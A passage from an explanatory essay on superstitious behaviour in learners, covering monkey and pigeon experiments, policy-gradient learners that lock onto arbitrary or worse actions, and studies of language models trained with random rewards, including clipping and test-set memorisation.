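| Neutral | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Discouraging | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The rankings from training also held for pairs that the monkeys had never seen together. This was true of all three monkeys under the neutral schedule and two of the three under the discouraging one.

Reward learning is enough to explain the strength of the ranking in the neutral case. The program updates its estimate only for the picture it has just chosen, so a picture that gets ahead through early luck is chosen more often and has more chances to stay ahead. The discouraging schedule breaks this loop because choosing a picture makes it less likely to be rewarded the next time it is chosen. A learner driven by reward should then end up with no favourites, as the program did.

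The program's failure should be interpreted with care, however, because Jin and colleagues had fitted its settings to the monkeys' own choices. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the choices are. Under the discouraging schedule, the best-fitting temperature for two of the monkeys was so high that, side preferences apart, the program would have chosen a picture certain to bring a reward over one certain not to only 51 or 52% of the time. In this fit, the history of rewards was almost no help in predicting what these monkeys did. A separate analysis supports this, because on the unordered set the monkeys were as likely to repeat a choice after losing as after winning.

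Jin and colleagues conclude that the monkeys imposed an abstract order on random events, most plausibly by generalising from past experience. The monkeys had practised with ordered sets for between a month and several years, and half of the pairs they saw really were ordered, so it was sensible to assume the others were too. The researchers add that feedback contradicting an assumed order might slow the animal's learning and so protect the assumption.

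But a monkey that likes some pictures more than others would produce much the same data, even with no idea of order. Its choices would form a ranking, extend to new pairs and not depend on reward. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms do not explain which order a monkey adopts, and that an explanation will have to account for such intrinsic preferences. Testing monkeys that have never seen an ordered set would help to separate the two explanations, because these monkeys should still prefer certain pictures but should have no expectation of order to generalise from earlier sets.

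A later experiment with people, *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, used the same kind of discouraging schedule. One group chose among combinations of geometric shapes and another among natural images. Both groups formed stable rankings, and neither an optimised Q-learning agent nor a random one reproduced their choices. The effect was marginally stronger for the shapes, which is slight evidence against the idea that people were merely picking attractive photographs, although people can have favourite shapes too.

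The rewards given during the experiment cannot account for the preference, so it must come from something the learner already had, whether a taste or an expectation that choices have right answers. The debate over Skinner's pigeons ended with a similar conclusion, that the rituals came from the pigeons' prior behaviour.

### Asking a pigeon whether it did it

If learners bring expectations with them, they can be superstitious without being bad at detecting causes. Killeen tested this in 1978 with an experiment that *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes and partly repeats. A pigeon pecked at a lit key. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the light went off independently of the pecking. Two side keys then lit up so that the pigeon could indicate whether it had caused the change. Pecking the right-hand key earned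 food if it had, and pecking the left-hand key earned food if it had not.

The pigeons were correct on 80 to 90% of trials. They leaned towards "I did it" when their last peck had come very shortly before the light went off. They also shifted towards whichever answer paid more. This second result is what one would expect of a sensible gambler. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability q that the peck caused the change, and that correct answers pay R₁ for "I did it" and R₀ for "I didn't". Claiming the credit pays better on average whenever

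q > R₀ / (R₀ + R₁)

If both correct answers earn the same reward, the bird should answer "I did it" when q, the probability that it caused the event, is above one half. If a correct "I did it" earns three times as much reward, the bird should give that answer whenever q is above one quarter, and it will then often be wrong. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from this kind of bias, not from an inability to tell cause from coincidence.

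Skinner's birds received food, however, while Killeen's judged whether they had turned off a light. Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons with both outcomes and with a blackout. The birds judged well when the light went off, less well after a three-second blackout, and close to chance after three seconds of food. Extra training helped only a little. The birds had no general bias towards answering that they had caused the outcome, but all six favoured the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for.

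Gomes-Ng and colleagues take the absence of bias as support for Killeen, but the poor accuracy after food counts against his view. A bird that guesses will take credit for about half of the meals it did not cause, and a habit could grow from that without any bias. In Killeen's defence, the pigeons answered only after eating. Food may have disrupted their memory of what came before it, or turning to the hopper may have made them lose their place at the keys, so they might have judged the cause well enough when the food arrived but been unable to report it three seconds later.

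### When acting on a false association pays

Foster and Kokko (2009), in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-Like Behaviour*, apply the gambler's reasoning to natural selection. In an example retold by Inside Science, a mouse hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Let p be the probability that the rustle really does mean a cat, b the benefit of having fled if it does, and c the cost of fleeing. Fleeing is the better policy when

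p × b > c

If fleeing loses the mouse 1 point and escaping a cat gains it 200, the mouse should run whenever the chance of a cat is above 1 in 200. This policy can be good even if most of the flights are unnecessary, as with the branch that resembles a snake.

The inequality holds for any such bet, but how much superstition it justifies depends on the values used in it. The benefit b must be what the action itself achieves. A mouse that turns in circles when it hears a rustle gains nothing even if the cat is real, so b is zero and no danger is great enough to justify the circling. For a ritual like this, p is the chance that the ritual works at all, so high stakes cannot justify it for a learner that knows it has no effect.

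The argument also depends on the mouse being unable to tell one rustle from another. If wind and cats sound different and listening for a moment is safe, a mouse that learns the difference will do better than one that runs from both. Fleeing needlessly from one kind of noise does little harm, but a field has many noises, and a mouse that fled from all of them would starve. Each association therefore needs a p large enough for the benefit of fleeing to outweigh the harm.

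The inequality also assumes that each occasion is the last. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a ritual reliably secures something worth 40, and performing it takes effort worth 1. The expected benefit is 2, so on a single occasion the learner should perform it. But if skipping the ritual once would show whether it works, the learner gives up an expected net gain of 1 and most probably saves that effort every time afterwards. The test is worth making if there are at least two further occasions. A pigeon waiting for grain could safely run such a test, whereas a mouse that stays put to find out what caused a rustle may die before it can use the answer. The case for calling a superstition reasonable is therefore much stronger when wrongly omitting the ritual is fatal than when it means missing one meal.

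Gomes-Ng and colleagues consider their results somewhat at odds with the idea that evolution predisposes animals to assume that they cause things. This is a fair objection to a predisposition that operates everywhere, but the wager predicts a bias only where one mistake is worse than the other, and in their experiment both kinds of correct answer earned similar amounts of food. Killeen's pigeons, whose rewards did differ, showed the bias the wager predicts. According to Inside Science, Killeen has since come to think that too little data or prior beliefs could also lead birds to the wrong conclusion.

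### Why occasional reward is slow to unlearn

Insufficient data is a particular problem when rewards are intermittent. If an action has always produced a reward, a single miss is decisive evidence that something has changed. If it produces a reward 1 time in 20, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so they give a learner hardly any reason to stop.

| How often the action used to pay | Probability of ten misses in a row if nothing has changed | Misses needed before that probability falls below 5% |
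|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 1 time in 5 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 1 time in 20 | 0.60 | 59 |

The basic update rule does not capture this. With a step size of 0.1, each miss reduces the estimate by a tenth, so estimates of 1 and 0.05 both halve after seven misses. The action that was always rewarded starts with the higher estimate, so it would take longer to unlearn. To persist longer after occasional reward, a learner needs some record of how often misses normally occur, and a single running estimate of value cannot distinguish a reliable small reward from an unreliable large one.

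A superstition is harder still to unlearn because the rewards keep coming, and even a person who sometimes leaves out the ritual may need a long time to learn anything. If the reward comes on 5% of occasions without the ritual, a person testing whether the ritual raises this to 10% needs about 220 occasions with it and 220 without it before a difference of that size is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). The volunteers who clicked alone had an easier task because their points came fairly often and they could pause, without losing anything, to test whether clicking made a difference.

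Inference of this kind has limits as an explanation of persistence. Skinner's hopping pigeon made more than 10,000 hops after the feeder stopped. Even if only 1 hop in 200 had previously coincided with food, the probability of 10,000 misses in a row with the feeder still running would be about 2 in 10²². A bird weighing the evidence would have concluded long before then that the feeder had stopped, and one counting missed meals rather than hops should have noticed within minutes. It might still have gone on hopping if hopping took little effort and the food might return, as it did when Skinner restarted the timer. Otherwise the hops have to come from a habit that fades far more slowly than the bird's reasons to expect food.

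## A policy-gradient learner paid the same for every action

A pigeon already has habits when an experiment begins, so we cannot tell from its rituals what effect food has by itself when it arrives regardless of what the pigeon does. A computer program can start without habits. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two buttons, A and B, and gets a reward of exactly 1 whichever it chooses. Its choices do not affect the reward, so any preference it develops must come from the way it learns.

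The programs described so far keep a value estimate for each action. A policy-gradient method instead adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

### Pushed at every step, but not on average

The program holds a score for each button, θ_A and θ_B. A softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities, and with two buttons only the difference z = θ_A − θ_B matters. The probability of choosing A is

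p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give 50%. *Small steps no more* (2025) sets out the ordinary policy-gradient update without a baseline:

1. Choose a button according to the policy and collect the reward R.
2. Raise the chosen button's score by η × (1 − its probability) × R, where η is the step size.
3. Lower the other button's score by η × (that button's probability) × R.

With R = 1, choosing A raises z by 2η(1 − p) and choosing B lowers it by 2ηp. Either way, the program becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. But it chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is

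p · 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2ηp = 0

Choosing the less likely button changes the odds more, which exactly offsets its being chosen less often. The program has no built-in bias towards either button, but its odds keep changing.

A variant called natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. For a softmax policy this amounts to adding ηR divided by the chosen button's probability to that button's score, and leaving the other score alone. The average change in z is again zero, but the individual steps are larger. With a step size of 0.1, the first choices have these effects:

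| Choices so far | Probability of A, ordinary | Probability of A, natural |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| A, then B | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| A twice | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| A ten times | 69.2% | 82.1% |
| A a hundred times | about 95% | about 99.998% |

With the lever and the dead button, the mistake was that credit went to the wrong action. Here each reward does come from the button the program has just pressed, but the update doesn't compare it with the reward the other button would have given.

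The program can make that comparison by subtracting a reference value b, called a baseline, from the reward, so that R − b replaces R in the update. With b = 1, R − b is always zero and the probabilities never change. With b = 0.5, the first choice of A raises its probability only to 51.2%. With b = 2, the first choice of A lowers its probability to 47.5%. The average change in z is zero in every case, so the baseline affects only how individual changes vary around that average.

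Real programs have to learn their baseline, and the policy drifts somewhat while they do. If b starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each reward, the updates shrink by a tenth each time and the policy soon stops changing. By then, ordinary policy gradient has typically moved it about 6 percentage points from even odds, in a random direction.

Intermittent reward is harder to correct for. If both buttons give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the right baseline is 0.5. Each win then counts as +0.5 and each loss as −0.5, so the program tends to repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss, as people did in the game where they typed sequences to find gems. No fixed baseline can remove this tendency, because it would have to equal both 0 and 1.

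### Habits that reverse and habits that lock in

A run of luck can become permanent if each repetition of an action reduces the probability of the others quickly enough. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) named this speed the committal rate in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. It is how quickly the probability of all other actions would shrink if the program happened to choose the same action forever.

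Under ordinary policy gradient, each choice of A raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, so the steps shrink as A becomes more likely. After t choices of A in a row, the probability of B is roughly 1/(2ηt). These probabilities sum to infinity, so B is bound to come up again. *Small steps no more* proves that ordinary policy gradient never settles on one action forever, whatever the constant step size. The proof does not require the rewards to differ, although the paper assumes elsewhere that no two actions have the same average reward.

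With two equal buttons, the difference z has no average drift and its steps are bounded. Such a process either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The difference cannot settle, because at any finite value the program keeps choosing both buttons, and each choice changes z. The program therefore repeatedly forms a preference, loses it and forms the opposite one. The reversals can take very long, since a program that chooses one button 99.9% of the time hardly ever tries the other. Someone who watched it for a few thousand choices could easily mistake a passing preference for a fixed habit.

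Natural policy gradient behaves differently because its steps do not shrink. Each choice of A raises z by at least η, so the probability of B falls exponentially as A is repeated, and these probabilities add up to a finite number. With a step size of 0.1 and even odds, the probability that the program presses A first and then never presses anything else is about 0.2%. Whatever has happened before, the currently favoured button always has at least that chance of being the only one pressed from then on. Because this chance never falls below a fixed level, the program is certain to lock onto one of the buttons eventually. From an even start, it is equally likely to be either.

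The preference does no harm while both buttons give the same reward. But suppose pressing A also carries a penalty of 0.05. In the coin machine, an agent that kept value estimates and sampled both options often enough would drop the useless press. Natural policy gradient without a baseline may keep pressing A. Mei and colleagues proved that it can lock onto any action when all rewards are positive.

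### Committing to the worse of two actions

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that this process can keep a learner choosing an action that earns nothing when a better one is available. The learner chose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0, using natural policy gradient with a constant baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 adds 1 to every reward, so the update treats the rewards as 2 and 1. Choosing the worse action therefore makes the learner more likely to choose it again. The policy can quickly move towards always taking the same action because it reinforces whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.

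Their proof that the program can stay with the worse action forever goes as follows:

1. Each choice of the worse action shifts the odds towards it by at least a fixed amount, the step size times the size of the baseline.
2. After t such choices in a row, the probability of the better action is therefore below a quantity that shrinks exponentially with t.
3. The probability of never choosing the better action is the product of the probabilities of choosing the worse one at every step. Those factors approach 1 so fast that the infinite product stays above zero.
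4. If the program starts out favouring the better action, a finite run of bad luck can still bring it to the point where this argument applies.

The simulations consisted of 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. These results show that the failure is common enough to matter. Two hundred steps cannot show that a program is stuck forever, but the proof covers that.

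Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the variance of the updates. To test whether variance was the cause here, Chung and colleagues used a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. They took the baseline that minimises the variance and shifted it up or down by 0.5, which raises the variance by the same amount either way. Some runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best action, while every run they plotted with the higher one reached the best. Even the minimum-variance baseline can fail on this problem. It is about 0.57 when all three actions are equally likely, so a reward of 0.7 still exceeds it, and choosing the second-best action makes that action more likely to be chosen again. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because only the best action then gets a positive update. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline always leads to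 the best action.

They also tested a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the baseline shifted down by 1, agents got stuck on a policy that reached none of the goals within the time limit, because a low enough baseline reinforces even actions that earn nothing. This is closer to a ritual than anything in the two-action problem, since the agents kept repeating movements that brought no reward.

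Ordinary policy gradient does not share the permanent failure. Chung and colleagues proved that with two actions and suitably shrinking step sizes, it converges on the better action whatever the baseline. *Small steps no more* extends this to any number of actions and any constant step size, provided the average rewards all differ. But convergence can take impractically long. In that paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs at step sizes of 1 and 10 found the best action. After a million steps, one run in ten at a step size of 100 was still far from the best result, as were three in ten at 1,000.

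Nearly equal rewards are also difficult for the theory. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds how much reward ordinary policy gradient loses while it learns, but the bound requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the smallest reward gap between the best action and any other. Halving the gap quarters the permitted step, and a gap of zero reduces it to zero. Larger steps are safe with only two actions, according to *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026). A later analysis, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), allows ties among the worse actions but still assumes a single best one. These guarantees concern finding the best action, so they don't limit which preference the program develops when all actions are equally good.

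### Why a value baseline helps

The baseline is usually the value of the current policy, meaning its expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why this baseline helps. It first shows that lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance of the natural policy gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain, with or without the baseline.

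The value baseline makes the updates less aggressive. As one action comes to dominate, the policy's average reward approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them shrinks and each further update gets smaller. The probability of the other actions then falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the program will try them again. Once it tries a better action often enough, the average rises above the dominant action's reward, and every further choice of the dominant action makes that action less likely.

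With a penalty of 0.05 for pressing A, even odds and a step size of 0.1, ordinary policy gradient without a baseline raises z by 0.095 when the program chooses A and lowers it by 0.1 when it chooses B. On average, z moves 0.0025 towards B, about a fortieth of the size of the individual steps. With the value baseline of 0.975, z falls by 0.0025 whichever action the program chooses, so the noise is gone and every step is in the right direction.

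Again, the guarantee is that the program will eventually succeed. In one simulation with 20 actions, the program started with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best action, which was worth 0.95. The best was worth 0.97, and individual rewards varied by about 3 in either direction. The program took about eight million steps to move away from the second-best action. The proof also uses the policy's true value, and Mei, Chung and colleagues left open what happens when a program has to estimate it.

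A value baseline does less to stop a learner from drifting toward one of two equally rewarded actions when a third action earns nothing. Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and a third earns 0, and a program chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its average reward is 0.7, so both rewarded actions do better than average. The program strengthens the first action more often than the second because it chooses it more often, so the first action's lead grows on average. No baseline changes this average growth.

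In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) demonstrated the effect with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. They used GRPO, a training method for language models whose baseline is the average reward of a group of samples. Even when the three correct outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in sampling put one ahead, and it ended up with nearly all the probability. The program had learnt that most outputs were wrong, but its choice among the correct ones was arbitrary.

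### How this compares with Skinner's loop

In the model of Skinner's loop, a bird spends a share p of its time on its ritual. A coincidence with food raises p by a(1 − p) and a miss lowers it by bp, so the ritual grows on average only when a exceeds b. For small steps, the ordinary policy-gradient learner follows the same equations with a and b both equal to 2ηp(1 − p), so its preference neither grows nor decays on average. Skinner's account needs hits to count for more than misses, but the two-button program develops preferences through accumulated chance alone. Adding an unrewarded action makes the leading rewarded action more likely over time on average, as happens to the ritual when a exceeds b.

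At the start, the program's two buttons can differ only in its odds of pressing them. If those odds are 95% to 5%, the program will show a strong habit from the first minute that training did not create. The pigeons also started with a bias, because food made certain movements likely before accidental reinforcement could favour them. With even starting odds, half of a large set of programs should end up preferring each button, whereas Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons mostly settled on the same wall-directed behaviour.

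The model also leaves out time. Each press is rewarded immediately, so there is no wait to fill with other behaviour and no earlier action that could be credited with a later reward. The model can explain how an arbitrary preference arises and persists, but not why a bird turns in circles just after eating and pecks when the next meal is due.

### The agent in the corner

Delay was central to the best-known early report of superstition in deep reinforcement learning, in which agents ran to a corner in the game Invest. Bontrager and colleagues trained the agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method that subtracts a learned value estimate from the reward. They were testing how such agents cope with four games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy, and noticed the behaviour while watching recordings.

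Early in training, the agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Because each investment brought an immediate loss, they then learnt to avoid the Blue Banker, the Red Banker and finally the Green Banker, and their scores fell. They later returned to the Green Banker and started waiting in the corner. They averaged about 70 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the consequences of their moves, averaged 190.

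Waiting in the corner is superstitious with respect to the payout, by the definition used here. The rules of the game fix when the banker returns, so we know without a withholding test that the payout does not depend on waiting.

It is less certain that the behaviour arose by accident. All five agents ran to the far right of the board and differed only in whether they chose the top or bottom corner. If each had just happened to be somewhere when the points arrived, their waiting places should have been more scattered. The shared preference for distant corners fits better with the explanation that the agents used the walk to time the wait. On that account, the delay made a long walk useful, and chance determined which of the two equally distant corners an agent used, much as it would with two equal buttons. Retraining the agents with the banker's return moved to 15 steps would help test this,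 because agents that use the walk as a timer should then pick somewhere nearer.

A poor strategy is not necessarily a superstitious one. In Flower, another of the four games, a flower is worth more the longer it grows, up to 10 points. The agents learnt a circuit around the flowers, then got so fast at it that the flowers had no time to grow, and the agents' scores dropped. Their timing was wrong, but they were not being superstitious, because picking a flower did earn the points.

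## Language models trained on random rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike the two-button program, it already has many habits when it starts training on rewards, because it has learnt to predict an enormous amount of text in a stage called pretraining. In 2025, researchers trained such models further with rewards decided by a coin toss, and some of the models became much better at mathematics.

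### Training on checkable answers

Normally this kind of training rewards a model when its final answer matches the known one. A widely used method for it is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. In the set-up that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used, each round runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 questions.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
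3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.
4. It makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. It does this in eight updates, each using an eighth of the answers.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

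GRPO also limits how far a round can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. For each token, the program tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

Here clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) equals ρ if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. A positive advantage therefore stops raising a token's probability once the token has become 20% more likely, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the token has become 20% less likely. In both cases, an advantage of the opposite sign can still move the probability back.

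### Replacing the checker with a coin

Shao and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them. After 300 training steps with rewards for correct answers, its score rose by 29.1 points. When each answer instead had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

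Even when most of the answers rewarded by coin toss are correct, this does not explain why such rewards work, because most of the penalised answers are correct too. If 12 of the 16 answers are correct, about six of those receive a reward and six do not, so the average advantage of a correct answer is zero.

Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% also led to large gains, though at different speeds, while nothing changed at 0%. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of questions produce any reward. When one does, the rewarded answer usually has an advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 have about −0.26 each, so even very rare rewards can change the model.

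The reported gain differs between versions of the work. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post by one of the co-authors, gives lower figures for both random and correct rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote another early abstract. The table gives gains in percentage points. "Boxed answer" means rewarding any answer that puts its result in a box, and "wrong answer" means rewarding only answers that match a chosen wrong result.

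| Version | Random | Boxed answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, May 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| Abstract quoted by Chandak and colleagues | 21.4 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| Shao and colleagues, June 2025 | 21.4 | 13.8 | 24.1 | 29.1 |

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, keeps the gains of 21.4 for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. In every version, random rewards produce roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The ranking of the uninformative rewards changes between versions, so it supports few conclusions.

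### What the coin tosses amplified

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it also wrote out the output it predicted. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The share of answers that used it rose to over 90% under all the uninformative rewards and reached 95.6% under random ones. Under correct rewards, the share rose at first and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

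Before training, 60.9% of the model's answers with code were correct. The June 2025 paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% as the accuracy of answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. If the model had used code in 95.6% of its answers and the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, its score would have risen to about 59.5%. That increase accounts for roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

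Some of the remaining gain may come from answers that are easier to parse and less repetitive. At the start, the checker could extract a final result from only 78.9% of the model's answers. The model also tended to repeat itself, and rewarding it only for avoiding repetition raised its score. Not every gain depended on code. When the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python, the boxed-answer reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500.

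The starting score also understated the model's ability. Shao and colleagues put a passage of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler, in front of each question. Without any training, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as high as the 70.8% reached after training on random rewards. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect. But if filler text can produce almost the same improvement, much of the gain from random rewards came from an ability that the model's standard prompt had failed to elicit.

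Other models benefited much less. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the uninformative rewards but not clearly with random ones. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. The conference version therefore recommends testing new reward schemes on several model families and including a random reward as a control. The random reward serves the same purpose as free food in a conditioning experiment, since any change it produces cannot come from what the reward being tested was supposed to teach.

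### Could clipping favour old habits?

Without clipping, random rewards push each token's probability up as much as down on average. This balance also distinguishes GRPO from learners that show committal behaviour, in which a low baseline strengthens almost any action the learner takes. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping favours what the model already tends to write, but they left the exact mechanism for future work. In their February 2026 revision, they presented this bias as the explanation.

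The limits are proportional to a token's starting probability:

| Probability when the model wrote the answer | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest rise before the clip acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | no limit in practice |

Rewards stop raising a token's probability in a round once it has grown by 20%. A token at 0.60 can therefore gain 0.12 and a token at 0.01 only 0.002, but if both reach the limit, the ratio between them doesn't change. The more important difference is that the rare token reaches its limit more easily. In a softmax policy, its score has to rise by only 0.18, while the common token's has to rise by 0.54.

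For a token with probability 0.85, the clip's upper limit is above 1, so it never blocks a rise, but its lower limit still blocks further falls below 0.68. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards therefore no longer cancel, and the token tends to become more likely. Over many tokens, the model should come to produce more of the text it was already likely to produce.

Shao and colleagues tested this by switching the clip off in the code, or by changing either of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per round, which leaves nothing to clip. Code reasoning and accuracy rose together when the clip was in place, but there was no reliable improvement on average without it. However, the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had too little training. The runs with the clip switched off varied enormously, and some reached high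 accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it.

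Their runs are stronger evidence than that calculation, because they show that a model can improve on random rewards without clipping. The calculation is weaker because the ordinary signal is random and mostly cancels over time, whereas a bias adds up. A steady push one seventeenth the size of a random one would have the same total effect after about 300 updates, and 300 training steps of eight updates each make 2,400.

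Both groups agree that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied. Chen and colleagues measured the policy's entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs and low when it concentrates on a few. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. So clipping probably strengthens existing habits, as Shao and colleagues propose. But accuracy rose in some runs where entropy was rising, so strengthening those habits cannot be the only way accuracy improves.

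### Memorised test questions

The habit that random rewards strengthened may have been reciting memorised answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 during pretraining by giving it the first 60% of each question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly despite seeing only part of each. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly.

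Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data, and trained the model on problems that took five or ten steps to solve. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most a small gain on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Shao and colleagues had found a similar contrast on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points, but most of the gain from uninformative rewards disappeared on the 2025 exam, which came out after the models had finished pretraining.

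This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 depended partly on familiar questions. However, it does not separate the effect of memory from other differences between the two tests. The new arithmetic problems often had answers with many decimal places, and the model's token predictions were much less confident than on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues use the clipping hypothesis to explain how memorised answers come back, since clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability. If that explanation is right, training could amplify a well-practised method in the same way.

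The two are hard to separate in this model. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate on well-known questions with changed numbers, which reciting an answer cannot explain. But it stopped writing code when the same problem came with a different story. The co-author's post on Interconnects suggests that the model had trained on near-copies of the test questions with different numbers. If so, it could have learnt a procedure that works on new numbers but only in familiar wording.

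Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Copying internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one recovered much of the improvement. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower scores on the contaminated tests by scaling particular neurons in this part of the network.

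These interventions identify parts of the network that matter to the gain, but they are weaker evidence that the gain comes from memory. Yan and colleagues treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any questions the model newly solved by writing code. On LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leaks, the score rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. They attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had, so even on their account memory does not explain every improvement.

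### Why a stronger model might have less to lose

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation that would also cover models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A distilled Llama model, trained on a stronger model's answers, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Around step 150 its updates grew out of control and its accuracy collapsed, but with clipping it made comparable gains. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, whose training data may also have included the test, gained less. Memorisation therefore does not guarantee an improvement. The Llama result does not show that memorisation is unnecessary, however, because the models it came from also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

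Their own explanation is reward misalignment, the credit that right answers lose when a coin replaces the checker. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are right. With true rewards, the right answers would together score n(1 − n/G) above the average. With a fair coin, the expected loss is

n(G − n) / G

and its variance is n(G − n) / 4G. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if half are right, 3 if 12 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. A model that is usually right therefore loses less and should have a steadier time in training. This fits the smoother curves that Chen and colleagues saw in stronger models. It also fits what happened when they trained on harder examination questions: Qwen2.5-Math-7B wandered without much improvement, while two stronger models made early gains.

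However, a smaller expected loss does not give right answers an advantage. The loss has the same formula as what right answers would have earned from true rewards, so coin-flip rewards give them no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetrical. A model with 2 right answers out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 14, yet weak models rarely benefit. Chen and colleagues add that in a strong model, less of the loss comes from cases where wrongly rewarded answers outnumber wrongly penalised ones. This distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it does not push a model towards right answers.

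### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested directly whether the learner itself makes a difference. They used two saved versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from after mid-training, a further stage of training on 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. On newly generated arithmetic word problems, the earlier version scored 2.5% at the start and the later one scored 13.5%.

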